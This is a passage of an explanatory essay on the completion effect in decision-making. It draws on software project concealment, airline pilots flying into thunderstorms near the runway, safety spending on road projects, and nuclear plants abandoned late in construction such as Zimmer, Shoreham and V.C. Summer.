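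Goal substitution would explain this, because bad news is an obstacle to finishing. But a manager who cares only about reputation, not about finishing, might also be more tempted to keep quiet near the end. Early in a project, the manager would have to hide a serious fault for years and would probably fail. Late in the project, the manager might have to hide it for only a month, and the team may even fix it in that time.

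The auditors' answers are loosely consistent with the link between nearness to completion and concealment. The auditors reported that decision makers had concealed negative information from top management in 39 percent of projects, distorted it in 44 percent and put a positive spin on it in 54 percent. Keil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between these answers and the answers about completion. Much of that correlation could arise because managers of troubled projects have more bad news to hide and more need to argue that the end is near.

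Misleading reports are common in software at every stage. An *MIT Sloan Management Review* article, which Shyam's Slide Share Presentations (2014) reposted, says that software project managers wrote biased reports 60 percent of the time, and erred towards optimism more than twice as often as towards pessimism. Fear is one likely reason, since auditors in the survey said that in 40 percent of projects the decision maker worked in a place where "bad news gets you killed". In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) argue that this reluctance to pass on bad news makes runaway projects worse.

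Researchers call such silence the mum effect, and they call it the deaf effect when managers receive bad news and ignore or discount it. Keil and colleagues counted both as escalation because in both cases the organisation contains evidence of failure and continues anyway. The difference matters for the completion effect because an executive who knows that a project is failing and wants to finish it may be showing the effect, while one who continues because the team has hidden the failure is only misinformed.

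Both problems can occur in one project. In late March 2013, an outside consulting firm clearly warned about problems with the American government's health insurance website, and senior White House officials reportedly heard about the warning in April. The launch still went badly. According to the article that Shyam's Slide Share Presentations reposted, lawmakers accused the contractors and the Obama administration of withholding information about the coming failure. An Entrepreneur article based on the same research reports that the researchers saw executives ignore or play down bad news in several studies.

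### What a review can do with a false report

Concealment weakens a review even when the reviewers are willing to stop any project that deserves it. Suppose a company reviews 100 projects, of which 20 ought to be stopped. The reviewers know only what the teams report, and they stop every project whose team admits to serious trouble. In an early review, 60 percent of the teams with bad projects admit to serious trouble. In a late review of another 100 projects, only 20 percent do. These rates are invented, but the direction of the change follows Jensen and colleagues' findings.

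| | Early review | Late review |
|---|---|---|
| Bad projects stopped | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Stop rate | 12% | 4% |
| Stopping strength | 60% | 20% |
| Projects with a clean report | 88 | 96 |
| Bad projects among those with a clean report | 8 (9%) | 16 (17%) |

The stopping strength falls by two-thirds, although the reviewers apply the same standard both times. Someone who saw only the decisions might conclude that the reviewers had become reluctant to stop the project near the end. A clean report also becomes weaker evidence at the stage when people are likely to find it most reassuring, because the project has come so far without apparent trouble. At a launch gate, where reviewers often depend on the team that built the product, this could matter as much as any wish they have to finish.

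Sending in auditors can make misreporting worse, as it did in cases described by Carrier Management (2014) in a summary of 14 studies. A team that sees auditors as opponents has more reason to hide its problems from them. Reviewers may learn more by examining the software themselves, for example by running it on realistic data, than by asking the team more questions.

Keil and colleagues recommended that managers decide at the start what would make them end a project, and set limits on cost and schedule that would trigger action. One of the experiments in Lee (2013), *An Investigation of the Relationships between Goals and Software Project Escalation*, gives this some support. In it, 349 information technology professionals read about a troubled software project that was either 10 or 90 percent complete. Some read that the project had begun with a tight budget of $60,000 and a schedule of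 10 months, and others that it had begun with a generous $100,000 and 20 months. A third version gave no figures, only a vague instruction to spend as little money and time as possible. Very tight goals and very specific goals each reduced participants' willingness to continue.

Keil and colleagues pointed out that strict limits have a drawback, because a company that ends every project at the first sign of escalation will also cancel some that would have succeeded. A limit also helps only if reviewers can tell when the project has reached it. If a project must be 90 percent complete by June, the team can easily satisfy the rule with a hopeful estimate. Reviewers can check a limit on money or time against the accounts and the calendar, without trusting the team's view of how much work is left.

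## Thunderstorm approaches and road building: risk near the end of a task

Airline pilots know how far they are from the runway, while software managers have to estimate how much work is left. Flights that run into storms therefore provide field data in which the distance to the end is measured. Because the destination is usually still worth reaching, the question shifts slightly to how much danger pilots accept to get there.

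### Airliners meeting storms near Dallas

When storms approach an airport, air traffic managers need to know which routes pilots will refuse to fly. To help predict this, Rhoda and Pawlak of MIT Lincoln Laboratory matched radar and flight records from nine stormy days at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1997. They were not looking for a completion effect. Their paper, *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft* (1999), covers 63 hours in which about 4,300 aircraft came in to land. Of these, 1,279 met storms, some more than once, for a total of 1,952 encounters. Pilots flew through the storm in 1,310 encounters and turned aside in 642.

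Software found the entries by comparing each aircraft's position with radar maps of the rain. It could not easily recognise detours, so an analyst watched animations of the flights, judged which aircraft had turned to avoid weather and drew a box around the storm they had avoided. Rhoda and Pawlak rated an entry by the heaviest rain along the aircraft's path, and a detour by the heaviest rain anywhere in the box. An aircraft that flew through the edge of a violent storm could therefore count as entering light rain, while one that avoided the same storm counted as avoiding heavy rain. This probably made pilots look more cautious than they were at every distance from the airport.

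Controllers expect pilots to avoid rain of level 3 or higher on a six-level scale. Pilots usually did so when they were more than 25 km from the airport, but within 25 km they entered 90 percent of the heavy storms they met, including some of level 5. Farther out, a storm's intensity was a good guide to whether pilots would enter it, but no measure of the weather predicted this near the airport, because nearly all pilots flew through.

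| Comparison | Heavy storms entered | Heavy storms entered |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the airport | Within 25 km: 266 of 297 (90%) | Beyond 25 km: 157 of 611 (26%) |
| Other aircraft, within 25 km | Following one: 211 of 220 (96%) | Leading: 22 of 51 (43%) |
| Schedule, beyond 25 km | Late: 14 of 36 (39%) | Not late: 31 of 175 (18%) |
| Approach path, within 25 km | With sharp turns: 67 of 79 (85%) | Straight in: 14 of 16 (88%) |

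The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises pilots to stay at least 20 miles from a severe thunderstorm. In *A Legal and Empirical Assessment of Air Carrier Thunderstorm Penetrations*, Rapoport and Sims (2024) say that airliners still fly into storms regularly. They report that a follow-up at Memphis also found that pilots flew into the storm in most encounters near the airport. Both are lawyers who represent injured passengers, so they have an interest in the argument.

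Rhoda and Pawlak counted a flight as late if it had already taken at least 15 minutes longer than scheduled to reach the Dallas area. Late flights were about twice as likely to enter heavy storms, even far from the airport. Late pilots have no less distance left to fly than punctual ones, so being closer to the airport can't explain the difference. They may want to avoid further delay, or they may be responding to the time already spent.

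Pilots also turned aside from only 31 percent of storms with frequent lightning at night, compared with 60 percent by day. They may judge storms partly by sight, in which case some flew into storms because they had poor information, not because they were willing to take risks.

### Leaders and followers

If a wish to finish drives pilots into storms, it should affect the pilot at the head of a queue as well as those behind, since they all get equally close to the runway. Rhoda and Pawlak defined a leader as an aircraft on a route that no other had used for ten minutes. Leaders entered 79 of the 298 heavy storms they met at all distances. Subtracting the storms within 25 km of the airport leaves 57 of 247, so the share that leaders entered rose from 23 percent farther out to 43 percent near the airport. The same subtraction for followers gives a rise from about a third to 96 percent. These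 figures are approximate because the published counts for leaders and followers don't add up exactly to the totals by distance.

The rise among leaders may reflect a completion effect, but most of the difference between 26 and 90 percent seems to depend on having another aircraft ahead. A follower has some reason for confidence, because pilots near an airport share a radio frequency and can hear whether those in front had a rough ride or gave up on landing. However, Rhoda and Pawlak warn that dangerous winds can develop in the few minutes between one aircraft and the next.

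Counts of aircraft that reached the storm also miss many that would have turned away if controllers had let them continue. On 19 May 1997, the Dallas traffic log recorded wind alerts on every runway and aircraft refusing approaches, and controllers halted all arrivals. Once controllers do this, pilots farther back in the queue have no approach to refuse, so they aren't counted as turning away.

### What distance stands for

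Rhoda and Pawlak listed several things that change as an aircraft comes in to land. Pilots have less room to turn without losing their place in the landing sequence. They are busier, and their radar picks up more clutter from the ground. They may be below the storm's core, where the storm is harder to judge. Controllers play a larger part, merging streams of traffic and passing on wind warnings that they don't have for storms farther away.

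Pilots who make sharp turns before landing have more to do, and their radar works less well during a turn. If workload and poor radar pictures explained why pilots flew into storms, these pilots should have entered more storms than those who flew straight in, but they did not. The comparison included only 16 straight-in encounters, however, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

Aircraft that turned aside within 25 km of the airport also flew much longer paths, on average, than those that went through the storms, while detours farther out added very little distance. In a conference abstract, *The Thunderstorm Penetration/Deviation Decision in the Terminal Area*, Rhoda and Pawlak called flying into storms near the airport "quite possibly a rational choice", although they also found it disturbing.

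Suppose each minute of delay costs $100, and flying through a particular storm carries a 1 in 500,000 chance of a serious accident costing $500 million. The expected accident cost of flying through the storm is then $1,000, the same as the cost of a ten-minute delay.

| Where the pilot meets the storm | Delay from turning aside | Cost of the delay | Expected cost of entering | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
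| Far from the airport | 3 minutes | $300 | $1,000 | Turn aside |
| Near the airport | 30 minutes | $3,000 | $1,000 | Enter |

This pilot weighs danger the same way both times and has no special wish to finish. The higher cost of a detour is enough to change the decision, just as a low remaining cost can justify finishing a poor project.

But the calculation assumes that the storm is equally dangerous in both places. An aircraft about to land has little speed or height to spare if the wind changes suddenly, so the risk near the runway may be much greater. Near the airport, entering the storm is the cheaper choice only while the chance of an accident is below about 1 in 170,000. No pilot can judge a probability that small from a radar screen, and a pilot could make the wrong choice for an entire career without having an accident.

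Turning away at the last moment can be dangerous as well. Several times in the Dallas data, severe weather had already filled the routes meant for aircraft that abandoned a landing. Several of the first aircraft to give up turned abruptly and flew into very heavy rain, and some met microbursts, sudden downdraughts that have caused many crashes. By that stage, a pilot may have no safe way to abandon the landing, even though doing so earlier would have been easy.

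### The same storms from above

In *Aircraft Encounters with Thunderstorms in Enroute vs. Terminal Airspace Above Memphis, Tennessee* (2002), Rhoda, Kocab and Pawlak compared aircraft that met the same storms at different stages of a journey. Their data covered six days in 1999, when 1,187 aircraft passed high over Memphis and 728 came in to land. They counted an overflying aircraft as apparently entering a storm if it spent at least 25 seconds in rain of level 2 or higher on a flat radar map, and used a similar method for arrivals.

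The overflying aircraft appeared to enter storms 369 times. Three-dimensional radar showed that in most of these cases they were above the rain, and that only six aircraft flew through level 2 rain and none through anything heavier. The arriving aircraft appeared to enter storms of at least level 2 414 times and turned aside 444 times.

Differences in pilots' options may explain part of this apparently very large effect of nearness. A pilot at cruising height can fly over a storm or pass it with a turn of ten or twenty degrees. Both are harder for a pilot coming in to land. A pilot who turns away at that stage usually goes to the back of the queue, perhaps through storms the aircraft has only just passed, and may have enough fuel for only one approach before heading for another airport. Rhoda and colleagues also found that nearly all pilots close to the airport stayed on course until one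 of them deviated, which fits the difference between leaders and followers at Dallas.

Departing aircraft would make a better comparison, because they fly low near the same runways at the start of a journey. If departing pilots turned away from storms that arriving pilots entered, low altitude and poor radar would be less convincing explanations. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a pilot on the ground can wait.

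Lin and Balakrishnan (2013), in *Prediction of Terminal-area Weather Penetration based on Operational Factors*, looked for other influences among flights arriving at Chicago O'Hare on eight stormy days in 2008. Severe weather near the airport was the best predictor of whether a flight would pass through it. The number of aircraft that had recently used the same route had some predictive value, and delay had less. Only about 67 of the roughly 4,450 flights in each test set entered severe weather.

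One storm shows why a pilot's distance from the destination can be misleading. On the night of 2 July 2008, few pilots flew through the storm while it was some way from O'Hare, and those who did mostly crossed its edges. Two hours later it reached the airport, and arriving aircraft flew through it. These pilots were closer to the end of their journeys, but the storm was also over their destination. Lin and Balakrishnan write of a similar moment that flights "simply had no other choice if they wanted to land at ORD" (O'Hare). But a pilot with enough fuel can wait or divert, and a strong attachment to the original destination would make those options easy to overlook.

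Longer flights were also more likely to enter severe weather. The completion effect predicts this difference, because at 50 km from O'Hare, a flight from Europe has completed a larger share of its journey than one from Ohio. Lin and Balakrishnan offer two other explanations. Long flights use larger aircraft, which can better withstand storms, and they are less likely to be held on the ground when the weather is at its worst. Aircraft type had almost no predictive value, so size is a weak explanation, but the difference in ground holds remains a plausible one.

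### Plan continuation error

Accident researchers use the term plan continuation error for keeping to a plan that no longer suits conditions because they have changed, and plan continuation bias for the tendency to do so. Pilots call it "press-on-itis" or "get-there-itis". It resembles escalation of commitment, except that a pilot may keep to a plan without investing anything more in it and without noticing that it has started to fail.

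In a 2006 article for the Flight Safety Foundation, Benjamin Berman and Key Dismukes described a NASA study of 19 airline accidents. The bias was apparent in at least nine of them, including the crash of American Airlines Flight 1420 in June 1999. The flight was approaching Little Rock, Arkansas, with a thunderstorm nearby, and the crew could not tell at first whether they would land before it arrived. Controllers then reported shifting winds, gusts, heavy rain and falling visibility. The crew changed runways, tried a visual approach, switched to an instrument approach and continued to a landing. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and 11 people died.

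Each report described part of the situation, and the crew had to combine them while flying a difficult approach after more than 16 hours awake. For several minutes their weather radar pointed away from the storm, and they forgot to prepare the wing panels that help an aircraft brake. Berman and Dismukes argue that almost any experienced crew with the same information could have made similar mistakes.

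Southwest Airlines had a rule similar to a gate, which required its aircraft to be on a steady approach by 1,000 feet above the runway. When Flight 1455 reached that height at Burbank, California, in March 2000, it was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the desired rate. The captain continued, and the aircraft crashed through a fence and stopped near a service station. The first officer saw that the approach was outside the limits but said nothing because the captain was already trying to correct it. The captain told investigators that he had no idea the aircraft was going so fast.

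If that is true, a heavy workload had narrowed the captain's attention, and he did not knowingly accept the danger in order to finish. Players in the fishing game similarly paid less attention to alternatives while filling a net. But the gate only required him to compare a few numbers with a limit and abandon the approach if they were too high. He did not have to judge whether he could still save the landing. Berman and Dismukes recommend that airlines treat such limits as firm rules, because pilots may feel free to bend guidelines.

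They suggest that experience can make pilots take greater risks. Most approaches outside the limits end in a safe landing, so pilots come to regard them as safe. People also tend to risk an unlikely disaster to avoid a small but certain loss, such as the time and fuel needed to go round again. This is close to Arkes and Blumer's explanation of why people keep funding a failing project, and it would apply at any distance from the runway.

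Owens (2013) reports in General Aviation News that the NASA researchers suggested the bias grows stronger near the destination. The accidents alone can't establish this, because a study of crashes leaves out the pilots who turned away and those who continued and landed safely. Landing is also dangerous even when the crew has no reason to change the plan.

### Private pilots in worsening weather

The evidence from small aircraft covers whole flights. A pilot flying under visual rules has to stay clear of cloud, because a pilot without instrument training can lose control or hit high ground within minutes of losing sight of the ground. Australia's transport safety investigator, ATSB (2019), counted 101 reports in ten years of pilots flying under visual rules into conditions that required instruments. Nine of these flights ended in accidents, which killed 21 people.

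An earlier ATSB study, *General Aviation Pilot Behaviours in the Face of Adverse Weather*, drew on 491 accident and incident reports and found that the chance of flying into such conditions rose as a flight went on and was highest in the last 20 percent of the distance. The completion effect predicts this, but the weather may explain part of it. Pilots can see the sky where they take off and stay on the ground if it looks bad, but for the destination they have only a forecast, which gets older throughout the flight. They also have to descend at the end, often towards cloud and hills.

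Recent cases show pilots pressing on near both the start and the end of a flight. In August 2022, a light aircraft bound for Archerfield, in Queensland, crashed in bad weather 19 nautical miles short of the airport. The head of the ATSB cited plan continuation bias, according to Australian Flying (2023). But the pilot had no instrument rating and had set off although forecasts already showed conditions that required one, so the pilot had accepted the risk long before nearing the destination. In January 2025, a pilot entered cloud just after leaving Bankstown, near Sydney, too early for nearness to the end to have played a part. ATSB's *Bankstown VFR into IMC incident demonstrates importance of early assessment* (2026) attributes the incident to poor preparation and the pilot's self-imposed pressure to proceed.

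Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) introduced bad weather either early or late in a simulated cross-country flight and measured how far pilots flew into it. In a separate experiment with 36 licensed pilots, those who had already flown farther were more likely to continue along a coast as the cloud got lower. The second result agrees with the Australian reports, though distance flown reflects both progress and time already spent.

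In another simulator experiment, by contrast, pilots with a financial reason to continue flew longer into bad weather than other pilots did when they met it early in the flight. The researcher had expected them to fly longest when they met it late. Pilots who have just begun a flight may still be relying on the forecast and take longer to accept that it was wrong. If so, pilots may sometimes press on because they misjudge the weather, and the remedy would be better information and training rather than a warning about wanting to get home.

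### Accidents in the middle of road projects

A pilot's safest choice is often not to land as planned, but a manager building a road can usually make the site safer without abandoning the project. Road construction also lasts for months, much longer than a flight. Humphrey, Moon and colleagues (2004), in *Decision-making and behavior fluidity*, studied how priorities changed during such projects, first in the laboratory and then in industry records.

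In the laboratory, participants rated finishing the task as more important as the project advanced, and economic aims such as staying within budget as less important. This is the shift in priorities that Garland and Conlon had proposed, and it is more direct evidence of goal substitution than a rising willingness to invest would be. Someone who continues only because little remains to pay would also be more willing to invest, but would have no reason to care less about the budget.

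Participants devoted the least additional money to safety in the middle of a project and more at the beginning and end, so safety spending did not simply fall with the budget. *Decision-making and behavior fluidity* reports a matching pattern in the road-construction records, where worker accidents peaked near the midpoint.

Neither the laboratory results nor the accident records fit the simple account that the wish to finish pushes aside every other aim. If it did, spending on safety should have kept falling and accidents should have been most common at the end, when a goal gradient might also lead workers to hurry and get hurt. The results and records look more like the midpoint dip that He and Mittal predicted, although they predicted a dip in willingness to invest, not in attention to safety.

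More accidents in the middle of a road project do not necessarily mean that the work is more dangerous at that stage. The workforce may also be largest then, as in this invented example.

| Stage | Hours worked | Accidents | Accidents per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 20,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle third | 60,000 | 6 | 1 |
| Final third | 20,000 | 4 | 2 |

Half of the accidents happen in the middle of the project, but an hour's work is twice as dangerous at the end. Risk also depends on the type of work, since moving earth beside traffic and painting lines on a finished road carry different risks. Reporting could change too. If managers conceal other bad news near completion, they may also leave out minor injuries, which would make safety falsely appear to improve in the records.

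The laboratory results make these explanations less likely to account for the whole pattern, because the number of hours worked on a road can't explain why participants spent less on safety halfway through an imaginary project. But participants chose how much to add at each stage, and barriers or training bought at the start may still protect people later, so low spending in the middle is a sign of less attention to safety but doesn't always mean less protection.

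### When safety helps people finish

Focusing more on finishing can lead people to spend more on safety if an accident would delay completion. A serious injury in the last month of a road project could close the site and postpone the opening. Extra barriers make that less likely, and a manager who has stopped worrying about the budget will find them easier to approve. In the middle of the project, when the opening is far away and the budget still matters, the same barriers may look like an unnecessary expense.

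For the pilot near Dallas, safety conflicts with finishing. A crash would prevent the landing but is unlikely, while turning aside would certainly delay it. Someone who cares mainly about arriving might therefore check the instruments carefully and still fly into the storm. The same person could adopt safety measures that let the work continue, as a cautious road builder would, but take a reckless pilot's risks when safety means stopping.

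Humphrey and colleagues' results concern spending on safety, so they don't show what managers would do if the only safe choice were to halt the work. An experimenter could present participants with a hazard when a project is 10, 50 or 90 percent complete. Some participants could choose whether to pay for protection, and others whether to close the project for a month, with both options costing the same in total and reducing the danger equally. If a focus on finishing explains the late rise in safety spending, people at 90 percent should readily pay for protection but resist the closure. If they have become more careful, they should be more willing than people at earlier stages to accept either option.

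## Nuclear plants stopped when nearly built

In November 1982, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, halted construction of the Zimmer nuclear plant in Ohio when it was 97 percent complete. The NRC acted partly because it had no assurance that the builders were following their construction permit. The owners never finished Zimmer as a nuclear plant. A few other very large projects have also stopped late, and they help show what it takes to overcome the pull toward finishing.

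### The last 3 percent at Zimmer

Zimmer's owners had spent $1.7 billion and needed another $1.8 billion to ensure the plant met the NRC's standards, according to the trade journal article *Zimmer conversion is one of a kind*. That estimate was about 34 times the $53 million that the last 3 percent of the work would have cost at the same rate as the first 97 percent.

Other, lower estimates still implied that Zimmer was about half complete by cost. *Zimmer's nuclear back end matches up* puts the cost of meeting the safety requirements at $1.5 billion. *Zimmer cancellation looms; CG and E mulls its options* reports that the engineering firm Bechtel raised its estimate of the plant's total cost to $3.1 billion, which implies that about $1.4 billion remained.

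The work at Zimmer was visible, unlike the missing parts of a software project, but nobody could show that it was good enough. A weld without proper inspection records may count as finished in a progress report, but the owners may still have to pay to have it tested and perhaps redone. In Time's *Mismanagement and safety lapses endanger an Ohio plant*, an NRC spokesman called Zimmer "the glaring example of construction goof-ups".

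A plant can also become less complete over time, as equipment ages or standards change. An executive hired to finish the Bellefonte plant in Alabama said it had been 95 percent done "at one time". The group planning to complete it expected to spend another $12 billion, Power Magazine reported.

After the NRC's order stopped work at Zimmer, the owners studied their options for 14 months. In January 1984 they chose to convert the plant to burn coal, at a further cost of $1.7 billion.

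| Way of finishing Zimmer | Further cost | Capacity | Further cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a nuclear plant | $1.5bn to $1.8bn | 800 megawatts | $1,875 to $2,250 |
| As a coal plant | $1.7bn | 1,300 megawatts | about $1,310 |

Coal costs more than nuclear fuel, so the table doesn't show which plant was the better investment. But for about the same money, the owners could have a much larger power station and would no longer need to satisfy the NRC. They could also reuse about 45 percent of what they had spent, according to *Nuke-to-coal switch nixed in Texas, still alive in Ohio*. In Arkes's tent experiment, people gave up a nearly finished product more readily when a roofer could use the material. Zimmer's owners were in a similar position, and they still had a power plant to finish. Their decision shows that people can drop a plan at 97 percent completion when they have a good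 alternative, but it doesn't show that these owners would have dropped theirs without one.

The NRC asked whether the builders had followed their permit, and the answer did not depend on whether the plant was 30 or 97 percent complete. The NRC also had not promised anyone a power station and would not lose the $1.7 billion. Without its order, the owners might have continued to believe that only 3 percent of the work remained.

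### A finished plant for one dollar

The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, had no large construction costs left. Its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), announced the project in the mid-1960s. In *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, Ross and Staw (1993) traced its cost from an estimated $75 million to more than $5 billion over 23 years. By 1985, LILCO had completed the plant and tested it at 5 percent of capacity, according to the New York State Comptroller.

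The obstacle was evacuation. Newsday reports that in 1983, Suffolk County's legislature voted 15 to 1 that people could not leave the county safely after an accident. Governor Mario Cuomo refused to approve LILCO's emergency plan and became determined to keep the plant closed. When talks about buying it dragged on for six months, the state prepared a $7.8 billion bid for the entire company, according to Time.

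In May 1988, LILCO agreed to hand Shoreham to the state for $1. The company would pay more than $400 million to decommission the plant, and in return the state guaranteed it 5 percent rate increases in each of the next three years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. The two sides reached a final agreement in early 1989. Six weeks later, the NRC granted Shoreham an operating licence, Lochbaum (2012) writes in *Fission Stories #74*. Richard Kessel, who later led the state authority that took over the plant, told the Long Island Press that Shoreham would have operated commercially without the state's deal.

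LILCO's behaviour is consistent with a completion effect. It kept hoping for a licence for years, and the people who stopped the plant had never wanted to finish it. The state got its way by threatening a takeover, which made continuing less attractive, and guaranteeing rate increases, which made stopping more attractive. Even a company that badly wanted to open its plant might have accepted those terms.

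It is harder to say whether the state was right. Almost all the construction money had been spent, and dismantling the reactor would add further costs. On construction costs alone, the continuation rule favoured opening the plant. The case for stopping was the danger of an accident in a place that people might be unable to leave, and the NRC and the state disagreed about how much weight to give that danger. Customers had to pay most of the cost of a plant that never supplied them with power. An outside body that can veto a finished project may stop one that was worth opening.

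### Past spending and the customers' bill

Many utilities did not stop. In *Throwing good money after bad?*, De Bondt and Makhija (1988) asked whether sunk costs helped explain these utilities' investment in nuclear plants. They pointed to prudence reviews, in which state commissions judged whether a utility had spent money sensibly. Commissions had barred many utilities from recovering some of their construction costs, for reasons consistent with the sunk-cost effect.

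This is useful evidence from real investments, but a commission can find spending imprudent because a utility supervised its builders badly, even if the utility was right to continue. The commissioners also judged the spending after they knew how the projects had turned out. The plants that had used the most money were often the closest to completion, so the reviews can't separate the effect of past spending from the effect of nearness to completion.

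Regulation creates another difficulty, because money a utility has already spent on a plant may not be fully sunk. A commission may allow the utility to recover more of that money if the plant opens. Suppose a utility has spent $2 billion on a plant that will cost another $1 billion to finish and will then be worth only $0.8 billion. The commission will let the utility charge customers for all its spending if the plant operates, but for only half if the utility abandons it.

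| Decision | Utility still pays | Utility collects from customers | Utility's gain from now on | Gain to utility and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | $1bn | $3bn | +$2bn | −$0.2bn |
| Stop | nothing | $1bn | +$1bn | nothing |

The utility does better by finishing, although finishing wastes $0.2 billion. If it had already spent $4 billion, its advantage from finishing would grow from $1 billion to $2 billion. Higher past spending would therefore lead to more investment even if the utility's managers felt no attachment to the money already spent and no desire to finish.

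Regulatory commissions varied in how they treated abandoned plants. *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry* reports that they generally favoured investors, yet share prices still fell when utilities announced they were abandoning a plant. Investors evidently did not expect to get all their money back. The prospect of this loss gave managers a financial reason to continue, which researchers would have to account for before attributing a late decision to psychology.

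Uncertainty about the remaining cost can also justify continuing, or at least waiting. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, the economist Robert Pindyck separates two kinds of uncertainty, using nuclear plants as an example. Technical uncertainty is about how much work the project will need, which builders find out only by doing the work. Input cost uncertainty is about the prices and quantities of labour and materials, which can change whether or not anyone builds.

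Suppose a plant will be worth $6 billion and finishing it will cost either $4 billion or $10 billion, with equal probability. Committing to finish it now loses $1 billion on average. If the uncertainty comes from outside costs that will become clear in a year, the owners can wait and finish only if the cost is $4 billion, for an expected gain of $1 billion before the cost of the delay. If it comes from the difficulty of the work, they learn nothing by waiting, so building a little more to find out may be worthwhile.

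### Two plants and one bankrupt contractor

When Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, it was building four reactors of its AP1000 design, two at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina and two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Westinghouse had agreed to build them at fixed prices, but bankruptcy allowed it to reject those contracts and leave the owners with most of the overruns, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Rising Costs and Delays Doom New Nuclear Reactors in South Carolina* (2017). The owners of V.C. Summer stopped construction that July, while the owners of Vogtle continued.

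South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G) owned 55 percent of the V.C. Summer project, and Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility, owned the rest. At the end of March, SCE&G reported that the project was 64.1 percent complete. Within that total, engineering was 96 percent complete, procurement 88.2 percent, construction 34.3 percent and startup work 8.6 percent (Nuclear Engineering International, 2017). Most of the drawings and components were ready, but about two-thirds of the construction remained.

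The owners had spent about $9 billion. They estimated that the reactors would cost $17.9 billion before some of the interest, so they still had to find roughly $9 billion. That was almost as much as the $9.8 billion they had expected in 2008 to pay for the entire project.

Santee Cooper's share looked worse because it included interest, which grew with every year of delay. ENR reported that the utility had spent $4.7 billion and expected to spend $11.4 billion in total.

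| Project | Reported completion | Already spent | Estimated remaining cost | Share of total cost already spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmer | 97% | $1.7bn | $1.4bn to $1.8bn | 49% to 55% |
| Shoreham | 100% | more than $5bn | little construction | nearly all |
| V.C. Summer, Santee Cooper's share | 64% | $4.7bn | $6.7bn | 41% |

In a statement that Groundbreak Carolinas published as *Construction of V.C. Summer Units 2 and 3 Suspended*, Santee Cooper said it first saw detailed schedule and cost data from Westinghouse and a subcontractor after the bankruptcy. While the fixed-price contract held, the contractor was supposed to absorb most overruns, so the owners could treat the unpaid part of the contract as their remaining cost. The bankruptcy made them responsible for the actual remaining cost and let them see what it was.

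Total cost does not explain why Vogtle survived. ENR put the total cost of V.C. Summer at roughly $25 billion. Bloomberg Law's *America's Last Nuclear Project Gets Green Light from Georgia* (2017) reports that Vogtle's cost had risen to more than $25 billion when Georgia's regulators approved its completion in December 2017. Vogtle may still have been closer to completion or cheaper to finish, because these totals include money already spent. Measuring the effect of nearness would require figures for Vogtle's progress and remaining cost, calculated the same way as V.C. Summer's.

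### The partner who refused

V.C. Summer's two owners can be compared more directly because they shared the same reactors at the same stage. Davis (2017) reported in *SCANA, Santee Cooper Halt V. C. Summer Nuclear Plant Construction* that they studied the cost to complete separately. SCANA, the parent company of SCE&G, considered finishing one reactor and suspending the other, but Santee Cooper was unwilling to finish either. SCANA could not find another partner and abandoned the project the day Santee Cooper withdrew.

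Unlike the degree of completion, the effect on customers may explain why the owners disagreed. Santee Cooper said it would have to raise its rates by another 41 percent to finish both reactors, or by 37 percent to finish only one. Dropping a reactor would have halved the new capacity but hardly reduced the rate increase. In a statement quoted by Power Magazine, its chief executive said the utility could not ask customers "to pay for a project that has become uneconomical".

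In Georgia, the burden on each customer was much smaller. Georgia Power, the largest owner of Vogtle, expected the project to raise rates by about 10 percent in all, and customers were already paying half of that increase, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Georgia PSC approves Georgia Power's recommendation to move forward*. These are the companies' own forecasts and may not measure rates in the same way, but a further increase of about 5 percent is far smaller than one of 41 percent. Davis noted that Vogtle's owners could spread the cost among far more customers and had somewhat cheaper loans thanks to federal guarantees.

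Payments from Toshiba, Westinghouse's parent company, are a less convincing explanation. Toshiba agreed to pay $3.68 billion to Vogtle's owners and $2.17 billion to V.C. Summer's. SCANA planned to use its share to hold down rates after abandoning the reactors. The owners would receive the money whether or not they finished, so it could make either choice easier to afford, but it didn't make finishing a better investment than stopping.

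A project that needs every partner's agreement to continue has more chances to stop. If each of two partners has an independent 30 percent chance of wanting to withdraw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent. But the partners may all want to continue. Vogtle's four owners recommended continuing in August 2017 after reviewing the schedule, the cost to complete and the cost of cancelling, as World Nuclear News reported in *Georgia PSC approves Vogtle completion* (2017).

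Georgia's Public Service Commission could also have refused, since it controlled what Georgia Power could recover from its customers. But its chairman, Stan Wise, said that it was "not going to make a decision to discontinue" the project, Power Magazine reported. The commission voted unanimously to continue and used its power to negotiate over who would pay. Its conditions reduced what Georgia Power could collect by $1.7 billion over the life of the plant, according to Georgia CEO's *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Continued Construction of Nuclear Power Plant Vogtle* (2017).

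The commission's own staff had wanted tougher terms. According to the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, they recommended cancelling the reactors unless Georgia Power absorbed $4 billion of the cost. The commissioners did not use their veto, perhaps because they disagreed with their staff about the economics or because they wanted to see the reactors finished.

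Georgia Power accepted the conditions at once, as Davis reported in *Vogtle Expansion Will Continue* (2017). The two reactors joined the grid in 2023 and 2024 and were the most expensive in the United States, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics. The final cost includes billions that the owners had already spent by 2017, so it doesn't prove that they should have stopped then.

South Carolina's customers still faced costs after the reactors were cancelled. SCE&G's customers had been paying towards them since 2009, and after the cancellation SCANA said it would ask regulators to let it recover another $5 billion over 60 years, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Santee Cooper's board could refuse to spend more on its customers' behalf, but someone still had to pay for what the utilities had already built. The prospect of recovering that money probably made it easier for SCANA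 to stop, just as the promised rate increases had for LILCO.

### A buyer for the unfinished reactors

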